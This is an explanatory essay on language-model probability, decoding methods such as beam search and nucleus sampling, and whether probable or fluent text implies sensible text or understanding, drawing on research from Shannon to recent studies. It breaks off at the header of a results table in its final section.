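# Likely text and sensible text: how dialogue models are optimised, and whether fluency implies understanding

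## What does a language model predict, and what would it be to make sense?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models trained further so that their output reads as a reply rather than another web page. The initial training rewards accurate prediction of what people wrote, while the later training mainly rewards replies that people judge to be good. Neither aim is quite the same as making sense, and whether a system that reliably makes sense also understands what it produces is a separate question.

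### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokeniser splits the text based on how often strings of characters occur, so the splits can look odd. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". It then turns these tokens into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291, and the model works only with such numbers.

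Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, cut off the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* after "must be in want of a". The model should give "car" or "house" a much higher probability of coming next than "quickly" or "was".

To get from single tokens to a whole text, one multiplies. The chain rule of probability gives

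$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1}),$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. *N-gram Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to "the cat sat": the probability of "the", times that of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat". The rule is exact, and it makes the problem manageable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-word sentences, and nobody could estimate their probabilities by counting how often each one occurs. A model that can score the next token can score any of them.

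Older systems, called n-gram models, kept the counting feasible by shortening the context to the last few words. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed the effect in 1948. Under the heading *Series of Approximations to English*, he printed a sample in which each word depends only on the word before it. It begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Almost any four neighbouring words would fit into a real sentence, but the whole means nothing. Current models use far longer contexts, often many pages.

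Shannon also had the idea of measuring a language by how well someone can guess what comes next. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes asking a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter. After each wrong guess, Shannon revealed the right letter and the person went on to the next. In one passage the person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, and most of the errors fell at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in several ways. In a variant, the person kept guessing until the letter was right, and needed only one guess for 79 of 102 characters. Speakers of a language evidently have much statistical knowledge about it, most of which they could never write down.

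Shannon used the number of guesses to calculate how much information a letter of English carries. If all 27 characters were equally likely, each would carry about 4.76 bits. For a reader who already knows the preceding hundred letters, Shannon estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. The bounds come from small samples and a human guesser rather than an ideal one, and Shannon warned of sampling error, but they are so far below 4.76 that these limitations don't matter much.

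A language model plays the same game with explicit probabilities in place of ranked guesses, which makes scoring easy. Take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take the negative logarithm. The average of this quantity over a text is the cross-entropy loss:

$$H = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}).$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make this loss small. Perplexity, $2^H$, is the same quantity on another scale.

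Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 as they arrive. The sequence probability is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125 = 1/64. In bits, the tokens cost 1, 2 and 3, a total of 6 and an average of 2 bits a token. The perplexity is $2^2 = 4$, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean that it gave every actual token a probability of 1. (Shannon's bounds translate into a perplexity between roughly 1.5 and 2.5 per letter. Since tokens are longer than letters, one can't compare that directly with a modern model's figure.)

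The text used for such a test has to be new to the model, because a model that had merely stored its training text would otherwise get an excellent score. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* defines a good model as one that gives high probability to real sentences it was not trained on, and so computes perplexity on held-out text.

The formula does not measure truth, so a model lowers its loss by predicting a false sentence if people often write it. The formula also penalises overconfidence severely. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 10 bits, and if it gave zero, the loss is infinite. It is therefore safer to leave a little probability on almost every token, including those that would make no sense there.

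### From probabilities to text

A list of probabilities is not yet a reply. Something has to pick the tokens, and the rule for picking them is the decoding rule. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, survey dozens of these, most of them variations on a few ideas:

- Greedy choice takes the most probable token at every step.
- Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends each with every possible next token, and retains the few most probable results.
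- Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability.
- Temperature is a number that sharpens the distribution before the draw when it is below 1 and flattens it when it is above 1.
- Truncated sampling throws away the improbable tokens and draws from the rest, keeping either a fixed number of tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total (nucleus sampling).

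Greedy choice can miss the mode, the single most probable text. Say the model gives the first token "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.4, but the best continuation after "A" has only 0.3 while the best after "B" has 0.9. The greedy rule takes "A" and ends with a text of probability 0.18. A beam of two keeps "B" alive and finds the text with 0.36. (Finding the mode isn't always a blessing, since it is often a poor text.)

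Temperature is the number by which the system divides the model's raw scores before converting them to probabilities. If four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, a temperature of 0.5 raises the most likely token's probability to about 0.73, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.37. Neither setting changes the order of the candidates or the model itself. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the model has learned a whole distribution, and that blandness usually comes from cautious decoding, uniform prompts and the later training. People who complain that language models can only produce the average of the internet tend to overlook this.

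The prediction stage produces a base model, and post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, they train the model on examples of requests with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Developers also train models to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Lin argues that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and that the base model was never neutral, so it is wrong to picture post-training as a filter added to a neutral machine. Products often have filters too, but these are separate from the model.

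An assistant still produces a probability for each next token, but post-training changes what that probability refers to. In a base model, it estimates how text like the training text would continue. Given a quiz question, a base model may well continue with a second question, since quiz sheets are written that way. After post-training, an answer is much more likely. "Likely" therefore always means likely given some context and some training distribution. For Austen's sentence, a model whose training data contain the novel many times over should put nearly all its probability on "wife", while a model that was not trained on the novel has no such reason to prefer "wife" to "house".

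### Probable, fluent, sensible, true, understood

Shardlow and Przybyła use a short exchange that helps to distinguish several things people mean when they call a reply good. Someone asks in which city the world's oldest train station is, and the model answers "Manchester". Suppose this answer is probable because the training text often mentions Manchester in such contexts. It is also fluent, meaning grammatical, natural and locally coherent, whether or not it is true. It is sensible because a human judge would find that it makes sense in context and contradicts nothing said before. Developers of dialogue models later turned that judgement into a rating. Shardlow and Przybyła also count the answer as true.

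Small changes to the reply show that fluency, sense, truth and probability don't always occur together. "Liverpool" would be just as fluent and sensible, and perhaps nearly as probable, but false. "Trains run on rails" is fluent and true but doesn't answer the question, so hardly anyone would call it sensible. "Manchester oldest station is the" gets the fact across in broken English. "The city where the line from Liverpool ended in 1830" is fluent, sensible and true, but that exact string of words is very improbable, partly because nobody talks like that and partly because a longer text's probability is the product of more numbers below 1.

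The answer "Manchester" doesn't show whether the model understood the question, since a railway historian or a card index could have supplied the same word. Shardlow and Przybyła argue that the model didn't understand, because it doesn't know what a train station is and has only been trained on text in which the relevant words occur together. That is a fair description of where the answer came from, but it settles the matter only for someone who already accepts that nothing learned this way could amount to knowledge. Keller and Eisenmann reject that assumption, arguing that a simple objective can produce complicated machinery, as survival and reproduction did in animals.

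*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese trains extensively to predict Chinese tokens, until he can explain poems, solve problems and answer objections in Chinese without consulting a rulebook. Someone who thinks of language models as parrots would insist that he still doesn't understand Chinese. Many readers will immediately agree, but others will wonder what more he would have to be able to do to count as understanding it.

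### What people mean by understanding

The word "understanding" has no agreed definition, and people who argue about it are often asking for different things. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of real measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Which program understands falling objects better?

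If understanding is correct use, the test score seems to measure understanding directly, and LOOK-UP beats EQUATION. This view draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, so that understanding "bottle" means being able to use the word properly in different contexts. But LOOK-UP has no answer when asked about a time missing from its table, while EQUATION still gives one. The defensible version of this view therefore requires correct use across cases, including new ones, and a single right answer about Manchester is little evidence of understanding.

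Others hold that understanding depends on a system's internal structure, and that test scores are only indirect evidence of it. In a language model, they look for a world model, an internal representation of the situation a text describes, which the system uses to produce its output. EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, whereas LOOK-UP contains only a list of instances. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a stricter definition of this kind, on which a system understands a property of something when it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is connected to its target in a stable way, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks that present deep learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

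A further demand is that words refer to things. A system might handle the word "strawberry" well and still have no connection to strawberries. *Language writ large*, an article built around a dialogue with ChatGPT, argues that this connection requires sensorimotor grounding, the capacity to link words to things through perception and action, and that language models lack it completely. Chen and colleagues describe a more lenient view. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, yet people refer to him because they belong to a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Some philosophers think that a model joins the chain through the text people wrote. The disagreement is over which connections count, and better test scores would not obviously resolve it.

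Finally, some people use "understanding" to mean the conscious experience of grasping how things fit together. When someone who has been told that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth sees a bowling ball beside a peppercorn, their grasp of the fact seems to change. Chen and colleagues report that philosophers disagree on whether understanding requires this experience. In people, at least, feeling that they have understood something does not reliably show that they have.

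Whether a language model is conscious is a separate question from whether it understands in any of the other senses. Lin thinks current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but lack human-like, experiential understanding. Someone who makes experience a condition of understanding has to settle first whether the model is conscious, and there is no widely accepted way to measure consciousness.

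## Is the most likely text also the most sensible?

Meena was a chatbot that Google researchers trained on social media conversations. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) compares two decoding rules by listing ten of Meena's replies under each to the question "Why do you like the ocean?", ranked by probability adjusted for length. Under beam search, which looks for highly probable replies, the top two were "Why don't you like the ocean?" and "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The other eight are variations on these two, some differing only in punctuation.

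Random sampling produced lower-scoring replies that were much better answers. One calls the ocean "dark and mysterious" and mentions snorkelling and a degree in marine biology, another mentions the smell, and a short one is just "It's pretty and soothing." This was a single prompt, chosen as an illustration, and nobody rated the replies, but researchers have found the same pattern in many other systems. The pattern is puzzling because training raises the probability of the kind of text people write, and people mostly write things that make sense, so one would expect the most probable reply to be very sensible.

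### The most probable outcome is rarely a typical one

Part of the explanation is arithmetic and has nothing to do with language. Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51 and flip it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, since heads is the better bet on every flip. Any particular sequence with 51 heads and 49 tails is less probable, because 49 of its flips went the less likely way:

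$$\frac{0.51^{100}}{0.51^{51} \times 0.49^{49}} = \left(\frac{0.51}{0.49}\right)^{49} \approx 7.1$$

So 100 heads is about seven times more likely than any given sequence with 51 heads, but nobody who flips this coin should expect to see it. Only one sequence has 100 heads, and its probability is about $6 \times 10^{-30}$. There are about $10^{29}$ sequences with 51 heads, and their combined probability is about 8%. For all sequences with between 40 and 60 heads, the combined probability is more than 95%.

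The effect doesn't depend on the coin being nearly fair. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, consider 20 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. All heads is again the most probable sequence, with a probability of 0.08%, while the sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads have a combined probability of over 53%.

A reply that takes the most predictable option at every token is like a run of 100 heads. No single step is odd, but the whole is unlike what people normally write, because their sentences include some less predictable words. These words can appear in so many places and vary in so many ways that ordinary replies together hold most of the probability, although each one is very improbable. The reply about marine biology is improbable in this way, since a different sample would have had different details.

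The coin analogy explains why the most likely text need not resemble ordinary text, but not why it should be worse. A hundred heads is unusual, but there is nothing wrong with it, whereas "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." is a poor answer to the question.

### Many wordings share one meaning

A language model assigns probabilities to strings, whereas people judge a reply by its meaning. If a meaning can be worded in many ways, the model splits its probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a cup, a puddle and a whirlpool bath. People easily choose the whirlpool bath, but a language model gives some probability to every possible string, and a lot of it goes to "bathtub", which isn't an option.

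Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.4, "a bath" 0.2, "puddle" 0.03 and "whirlpool bath" 0.02. The probability of some kind of bath is then at least 0.62, but if only "puddle" and "whirlpool bath" are listed as answers, a program that compares their probabilities will pick "puddle". The same thing happened with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on a question about the most populous nation in North America. It ranked "USA" above "Canada", but when Holtzman and colleagues rewrote the right answer as "U.S. of A.", it ranked "Canada" higher.

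Their remedy is to measure how much the question raises each answer's probability, by dividing the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{lead-in})}$$

If the lead-in alone gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.0001 and "puddle" 0.003, and adding the question multiplies the bath's probability by 200 and the puddle's by 10, the bath scores higher. With the largest GPT-3 model, scoring answers this way raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question. But on the easier half of ARC, another science test, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%, so competition between wordings can't be the only thing that makes raw probability a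 poor guide.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that the competition can't change the model's answer when all the unlisted strings together hold less probability than the gap between the top two options. If the top two options have 0.7 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 lies elsewhere, giving all of that 0.1 to the runner-up would raise it only to 0.3. In the bath example, the gap is 0.01 and the unlisted strings hold nearly all the probability, so the condition isn't met.

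A dialogue model splits the probability of a reply among all the ways of wording it. Conversation has no list of options, so this does little harm to a program that samples, since any good wording will do, but it matters to a program that searches for the single most probable string. There are many reasons to like the ocean and many ways to word each one, but only a few natural ways to ask "Why don't you like the ocean?". That question can therefore be the most probable string even if the model assigns much more probability to answering than to asking a question in return.

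### The empty translation

The most extreme case comes from machine translation, even though the source sentence limits what a good output can be. Translation systems normally used beam search, which only approximates the most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a way to find it exactly. Checking every possible translation is infeasible, but a partial translation can't become more probable as words are added. The program can therefore discard a partial translation and all its continuations once it is less probable than the best complete translation found so far.

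Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search, which finds the translation a model rates most probable, on 2,169 English sentences being translated into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, exact search got 2.1, while beam search, which kept ten partial translations at each step, got 30.3. Beam search failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and this was largely why it was useful. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems needed the right amount of search error, which they called highly unsatisfactory.

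An example with made-up figures shows how an empty string can be more probable than a good translation. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word. A good translation has 40 tokens, with an average probability of 0.8 each. The whole translation then has a probability of $0.8^{40}$, or about 0.00013, so the empty string is more than seven times as probable. Longer translations tend to be even less probable, and in fact the mode was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. A larger and better model reduced the share of empty modes to 25.8%.

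Fixing the length removes much of the problem. On the roughly half of the test set where the computation was feasible, exact search among translations of the same length as the human one scored 37.9, slightly better than the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. Nobody knows the right length in advance, so the usual substitute is to divide the log probability by the number of tokens. With that correction, exact search scored 36.4. Its translations were no longer too short, but it still did no better than an approximate search without the correction.

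### Loops and gibberish

In text continuation and conversation, probable output tends to go wrong by repeating itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 partial texts began a plausible sentence about the researchers, then kept repeating the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico. With 64 or more, the output ended straight after the prompt, much like the empty translations.

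The loops sustain themselves because each repetition makes another more probable, which Holtzman and colleagues found for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including randomly chosen ones. This is presumably a side effect of good prediction, since names and phrases recur in real text. A human writer stops repeating them after a few mentions, but a rule that always follows the highest probability can repeat them indefinitely.

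Sampling from the model's full distribution fails in a different way. For the unicorn prompt, it produced "Bolivian Cavalleros" who speak a "paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing". GPT-2 has tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable at a given point, but together they come up often enough to matter. If they have a combined probability of 2% at each step, a 200-token text has less than a 2% chance of avoiding them all. One bad token also harms the text after it, because the model predicts everything that follows from a context that already makes less sense.

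"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" proposed nucleus sampling, which samples from a few tokens when the next word is nearly certain and from hundreds when many would do. The paper sensibly judged the results by how closely their perplexity matched that of human text, rather than by how low it was. Beam search produced text that was too predictable, and unrestricted sampling produced text that was not predictable enough. Nucleus sampling came closest to what people write.

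For some years it was unclear why cutting off improbable tokens works so well. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding every token below a probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token could really occur next. Without the threshold, an impossible token might be chosen, because the model gives even those a little probability.

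In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how the quality of text changes with its probability. They had GPT-2 continue short prompts by exactly 30 tokens, picked 100 continuations that ranged from very improbable to very probable, and asked 146 crowdworkers to rate them on a five-point scale. Quality rose with probability up to a log probability of about −58 and then fell, a pattern they called the likelihood trap. After a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons' start to the season, a continuation with a log probability of −74 was reasonable sports reporting, while one with −14 copied the prompt's first sentence.

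The exact turning point is unreliable, because the curve rests on 20 averages of five texts each and would surely move with another model or text length. The general shape is more trustworthy. It also fits Meena's decoding rule, which was to draw 20 replies at random and keep the most probable one, though that rule seems at first to contradict the findings above. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 0.5% of random samples were probable enough to lie beyond the turning point. At that rate, a batch of 20 contains such a text less than 10% of the time. Choosing the most probable of a few random replies therefore mostly stays on the rising part of the curve, while a thorough search goes past the turning point.

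Current practice still reflects these findings. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that beam search does well in translation and summarisation, where the length of a good output is fairly predictable, but is less suited to dialogue and stories. Temperature sampling is among the most common methods. Greedy choice is still widely used, though it often fails to find the most likely text.

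### Two explanations of the trap

In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) attribute the trap to what people expect from communication. In information theory, the information in a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a predictable text carries little. The entropy of a distribution is the average information of texts drawn from it. Their expected information hypothesis is that text seems human-like when its information is close to this average. Text with much less information is boring, and text with much more is hard to follow.

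For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51, every sequence of 100 flips with 51 heads carries 99.97 bits of information, which is exactly the average. A sequence of 100 heads carries 97.1 bits. The hypothesis adds that readers have become used to the average amount of information and dislike large departures from it.

To test this, Meister and colleagues had one model write stories from prompts and another summarise news articles, using decoding rules from greedy choice and beam search to several kinds of sampling. Five people rated each of over 3,000 texts. For each prompt or article, the team estimated the model's entropy from 100 random outputs, then checked whether the human-written text and the three best-rated outputs lay within one standard deviation of it. These texts fell within that range more often than random outputs did, and the difference was larger than chance would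 explain. Texts within the range also had higher average ratings than those outside it, and the worst-rated stories mostly erred by being too predictable.

That is decent evidence for a correlation, in English and on two tasks, but the theory is less good as an explanation. The width of the band doesn't follow from the theory, and the team settled on one standard deviation after looking at the distributions. More importantly, having the right amount of information can't be enough to make a text good, because a random sample from the model usually lies near the model's entropy by definition, and yet GPT-2's unrestricted samples were often gibberish.

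Ahmed and Singh argue that this happens because a model can be accurate at each step and still have the wrong entropy over a long text, as small errors add up. The average entropy of the model's output can then be far from that of the human language readers are used to. Their decoding method corrects the mismatch by looking ahead at how uncertain the model would be after each candidate token. It won more comparisons than the usual sampling rules in creative writing and summarisation, though the judges were language models.

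Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) instead blame the training data. In *MAP's not dead yet*, they argue that even a perfect model's most likely output would be bad if its data contained a tiny amount of repetitive junk. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good translation then has a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/20$ and each bad one has $\varepsilon/10$, so a good one remains the most likely output as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3, which is a very wide margin.

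If there are $2^{100}$ equally good ways to write the abstract of a scientific paper, the same calculation gives a limit of $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfectly trained model's most likely output must be bad, although sampling from the model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion attempts. This happens because the probability of bad text is concentrated on a few strings, while the probability of good text is spread over an enormous number.

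Other kinds of noise have the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which every word has a one in ten chance of being misspelt. A model that learned this collection perfectly would average ten misspellings per sample, and only about one sample in 38,000 would have none ($0.9^{100}$). Its mode would have no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is more likely than any particular misspelling. Searching for the mode is therefore not a bad idea in itself. It avoids varied errors that sampling would reproduce, although it is vulnerable to bad text that is always the same.

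They then computed exact modes for several models, including LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Its mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that other developers had trained to follow instructions. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly for factual questions with a single answer, while the empty modes of Alpaca and Guanaco were generally for open-ended requests. The account predicts this, because an open-ended request has many good responses that share the probability. In the translation model, the empty string became less probable as the source sentence got longer, but it was the mode more often because the probability of any particular good translation fell even faster.

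With the output length fixed, the modes of the translation model and of a story model were nearly always fluent and on topic, provided the length left room for a whole sentence. This is awkward for a strict version of the expected information hypothesis, because these texts read well despite being as predictable as a text of their length can be. However, the search was only feasible up to 12 tokens, which leaves little room for a loop. The continuations in Zhang and colleagues' experiment all had 30 tokens, and the most probable ones still repeated their prompts. Fixing the length therefore rules out the empty string but probably doesn't prevent repetition.

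The two accounts are compatible, and both are probably partly right. The contamination account better explains why the single most likely text is so often junk, and the information account better explains why highly predictable text bores people even when it is grammatical. Neither implies that improbable text is good. Most strings of tokens are extremely improbable and make no sense.

### When probability does predict a right answer

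These studies of text quality used older models and mostly asked people whether a text was good. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, asked the narrower question of whether newer models' more probable answers are more often correct. They used eight decoding methods and six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. The models came from the open Qwen and Olmo families and had at most about 8 billion weights. The paper gives the number of models as 14 in one place and 12 in another. The answer to their question depends on which comparison one makes.

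| What varies | What stays the same | Do more probable answers tend to be correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The question, along with its answer | Model, benchmark and decoding method | Usually yes, most strongly in mathematics |
| The settings of a decoding method | Model, benchmark and method | No consistent relation |
| The decoding method | Model and benchmark | No consistent relation |
| The answer | Model, method and question | No relation on average, except in mathematics |

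If a model's answer to one question is much more probable than its answer to another, the first answer is usually more likely to be correct. But when Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness was negative as often as positive, and it averaged about zero on five of the six benchmarks. Changing a method's settings usually made the output more probable, but it lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. No method reliably beat plain sampling at a low temperature.

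Differences in difficulty would allow probability to predict correctness across questions but fail within each one. Suppose a model gets an easy question right nine times out of ten, with each answer having a probability of around one in a hundred, and a hard question right two times out of ten, with each answer having a probability of around one in a million. When all the answers are pooled, the more probable ones are mostly right because they mostly belong to the easy question. Answers to the hard question also differ in probability, but those differences may come from wording, or from how many steps of working the model wrote out, since every extra token lowers the total probability. A correct solution with careful working can easily be less probable than a short wrong one.

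In a method called self-consistency, a program draws several answers to a question and takes the most common final result. Zenn and Geiping found that, with low-temperature sampling, this simple majority vote did better than giving more probable answers more weight. This makes sense because different ways of writing the same answer split its probability. Counting final results adds up all the solutions that arrive at "42", and so estimates the probability of the answer instead of the probability of one way of writing it down.

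Probability was a better guide to correctness where the model was already good. The correlation across questions rose with accuracy, and within a single question it tended to be higher when more of the 32 answers were right. This limits how much a model can improve by training on its own most probable answers, because on tasks where it does badly it would mostly reinforce its mistakes. The experiments also leave larger questions open, because the main ones used small models with the longer "thinking" mode switched off, and all the benchmarks have answers that a program can check. These correlations don't directly measure whether a conversational reply makes sense, which is less clear-cut.

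Base models and post-trained models differed most on IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as rules about its format. In base models the correlation across questions was negative, often strongly so, meaning that more probable responses tended to follow the instructions less often. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base model they examined most closely may have seen too little instruction-following text, or may have trouble distinguishing likely continuations that follow the rules from likely ones that break them. Text that ignores an unusual rule looks more like the rest of the web. In post-trained models the correlation was positive but small. Post-training had made responses that followed the instructions more likely, but a highly probable response was still only slightly more likely to have followed them.

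## Can a model tell an unlikely statement from a senseless one?

Almost any sentence longer than a few words has a tiny probability, whether or not it makes sense. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky used this to argue that statistics can't explain grammar. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". English speakers recognise that only the first is grammatical, though neither means anything. Chomsky assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of one, had ever occurred in English, and concluded that a statistical model would have to treat both as equally remote from English.

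That is true of a model that only counts. If "green ideas" and "ideas green" have never occurred, both counts are zero. But a model can give different probabilities to two things it has never seen. Fernando Pereira, a computer scientist, replied to Chomsky in 2000 with a simple model that learns from newspaper text to sort words into a few classes. It then predicts the next word by way of its class:

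$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{word}) = \sum_{c} P(\text{next word} \mid c) \times P(c \mid \text{word})$$

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a class of mostly nouns follows "green" 60% of the time, and "ideas" accounts for 0.1% of that class. The probability of "ideas" after "green" is then at least 0.0006, although the pair never occurred in the training text. If a class of mostly adjectives follows "ideas" only 2% of the time, and "green" accounts for 0.1% of that class, the probability of "green" after "ideas" is about 0.00002. Such differences multiply over the sentence, and Pereira's model made Chomsky's first sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the second.

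This answers Chomsky's objection about grammar but doesn't address meaning. The model favours "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" because adjectives, nouns, verbs and adverbs often come in that order, and "Tiny green frogs sleep quietly" has the same pattern. With so few classes, the model can hardly represent the fact that frogs sleep and ideas don't. To test current models on this, researchers have to write new sentences, because so many books quote Chomsky's that a model would very easily predict its last word.

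### Four kinds of event

A good test changes as little as possible between sentences. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, use sets like this one:

- Likely: "Someone cooled a drink with ice."
- Unlikely: "Someone cooled a drink with snow."
- Impossible: "Someone cooled a drink with fire."
- Meaningless: "Someone cooled a drink with yesterday."

Cooling a drink with fire breaks a law of nature, but we can imagine a world with different laws where it works. Changing the laws of nature wouldn't make sense of cooling a drink with yesterday, because the sentence needs a thing in that position and yesterday isn't one. Lepori and colleagues call this category inconceivable. They also include "The laptop bought the teacher", since a buyer has to be animate. Other researchers call the laptop sentence impossible, so their results appear to be about events that break laws of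 nature when they are really about inconceivable ones.

### What the probabilities show

In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), Tal Golan and colleagues at Columbia University tested older models on pairs of sentences where two models strongly disagreed about which sentence was more likely. They searched for such pairs or created them by altering natural sentences step by step. People then judged which sentence was more probable. Two models can seem equally good on ordinary sentences, but when they disagree about a pair, one of them must also disagree with the human answer.

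The team tested nine models on hundreds of sentence pairs. Eurasia Review's *Verbal Nonsense Reveals Limitations Of AI Chatbots*, a reprint of the university's announcement, gives the example of "That is the narrative we have been sold" and "This is the week you have been dying". People and GPT-2 chose the first, but BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts missing words, scored the second higher. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, tended to match people better than older networks and word-pair counts did, but every model made mistakes. The team deliberately looked for difficult pairs, so the results don't show how often models fail on ordinary text. Participants were also judging what they would be likely to read or hear, which isn't quite the same as what makes sense.

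Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, controlled the wording more tightly. They tested five models, from BERT to the 2023 model MPT, on 1,215 sentence pairs. In many pairs, the two sentences used the same words with the roles swapped. The models almost always scored sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" above ones like "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent in scoring sentences like "The nanny tutored the boy" above ones like "The boy tutored the nanny", though still better than chance.

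A plausible reason is that the laptop sentence breaks a rule about whole classes of words. Something like Pereira's model could learn that rule if its classes separated people from objects. Nannies and boys are both people, so the second pair requires knowledge of who usually teaches whom. The scores held up well when the researchers turned active sentences into passive ones, but less well when they used synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer". *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports a brain-imaging study that also suggests models organise meaning differently from people when it depends on word order.

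One could also ask a model which sentence is more plausible instead of comparing their probabilities. Kauf (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tried both methods and found log probabilities more reliable in both base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning generally left the probabilities as sensitive to plausibility as before and sometimes made them less so.

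Asking the model directly may work better with newer assistants. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, describes an informal experiment in which GPT-5 wrote meaningless but grammatical sentences about as well as adults did. One example from the experiment is "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". In Lupyan's preliminary tests, base models could write implausible sentences, such as "A cat barks at the dog", but struggled to write meaningless ones. The ability seemed to appear after fine-tuning on a small dataset, even one with no examples of grammatical judgements. If this holds up, post-training lets a model use on request a distinction it had already largely learned.

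### When the senseless sentence is more probable

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in most of the comparisons so far. The possible sentence is usually also the typical one, and its words usually suit the topic. A model could therefore do well by giving high probability to familiar events and related words, without representing what is possible.

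To separate these cues, they used sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor" and replaced the last word. Ending the sentence with "patient" or "guest" makes it unusual but possible, while "medication" or "stamp" makes it impossible, even though "medication" suits the topic. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. Guessing would score 50%.

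| Ending of the possible sentence | Against a related word, such as "medication" | Against an unrelated word, such as "stamp" |
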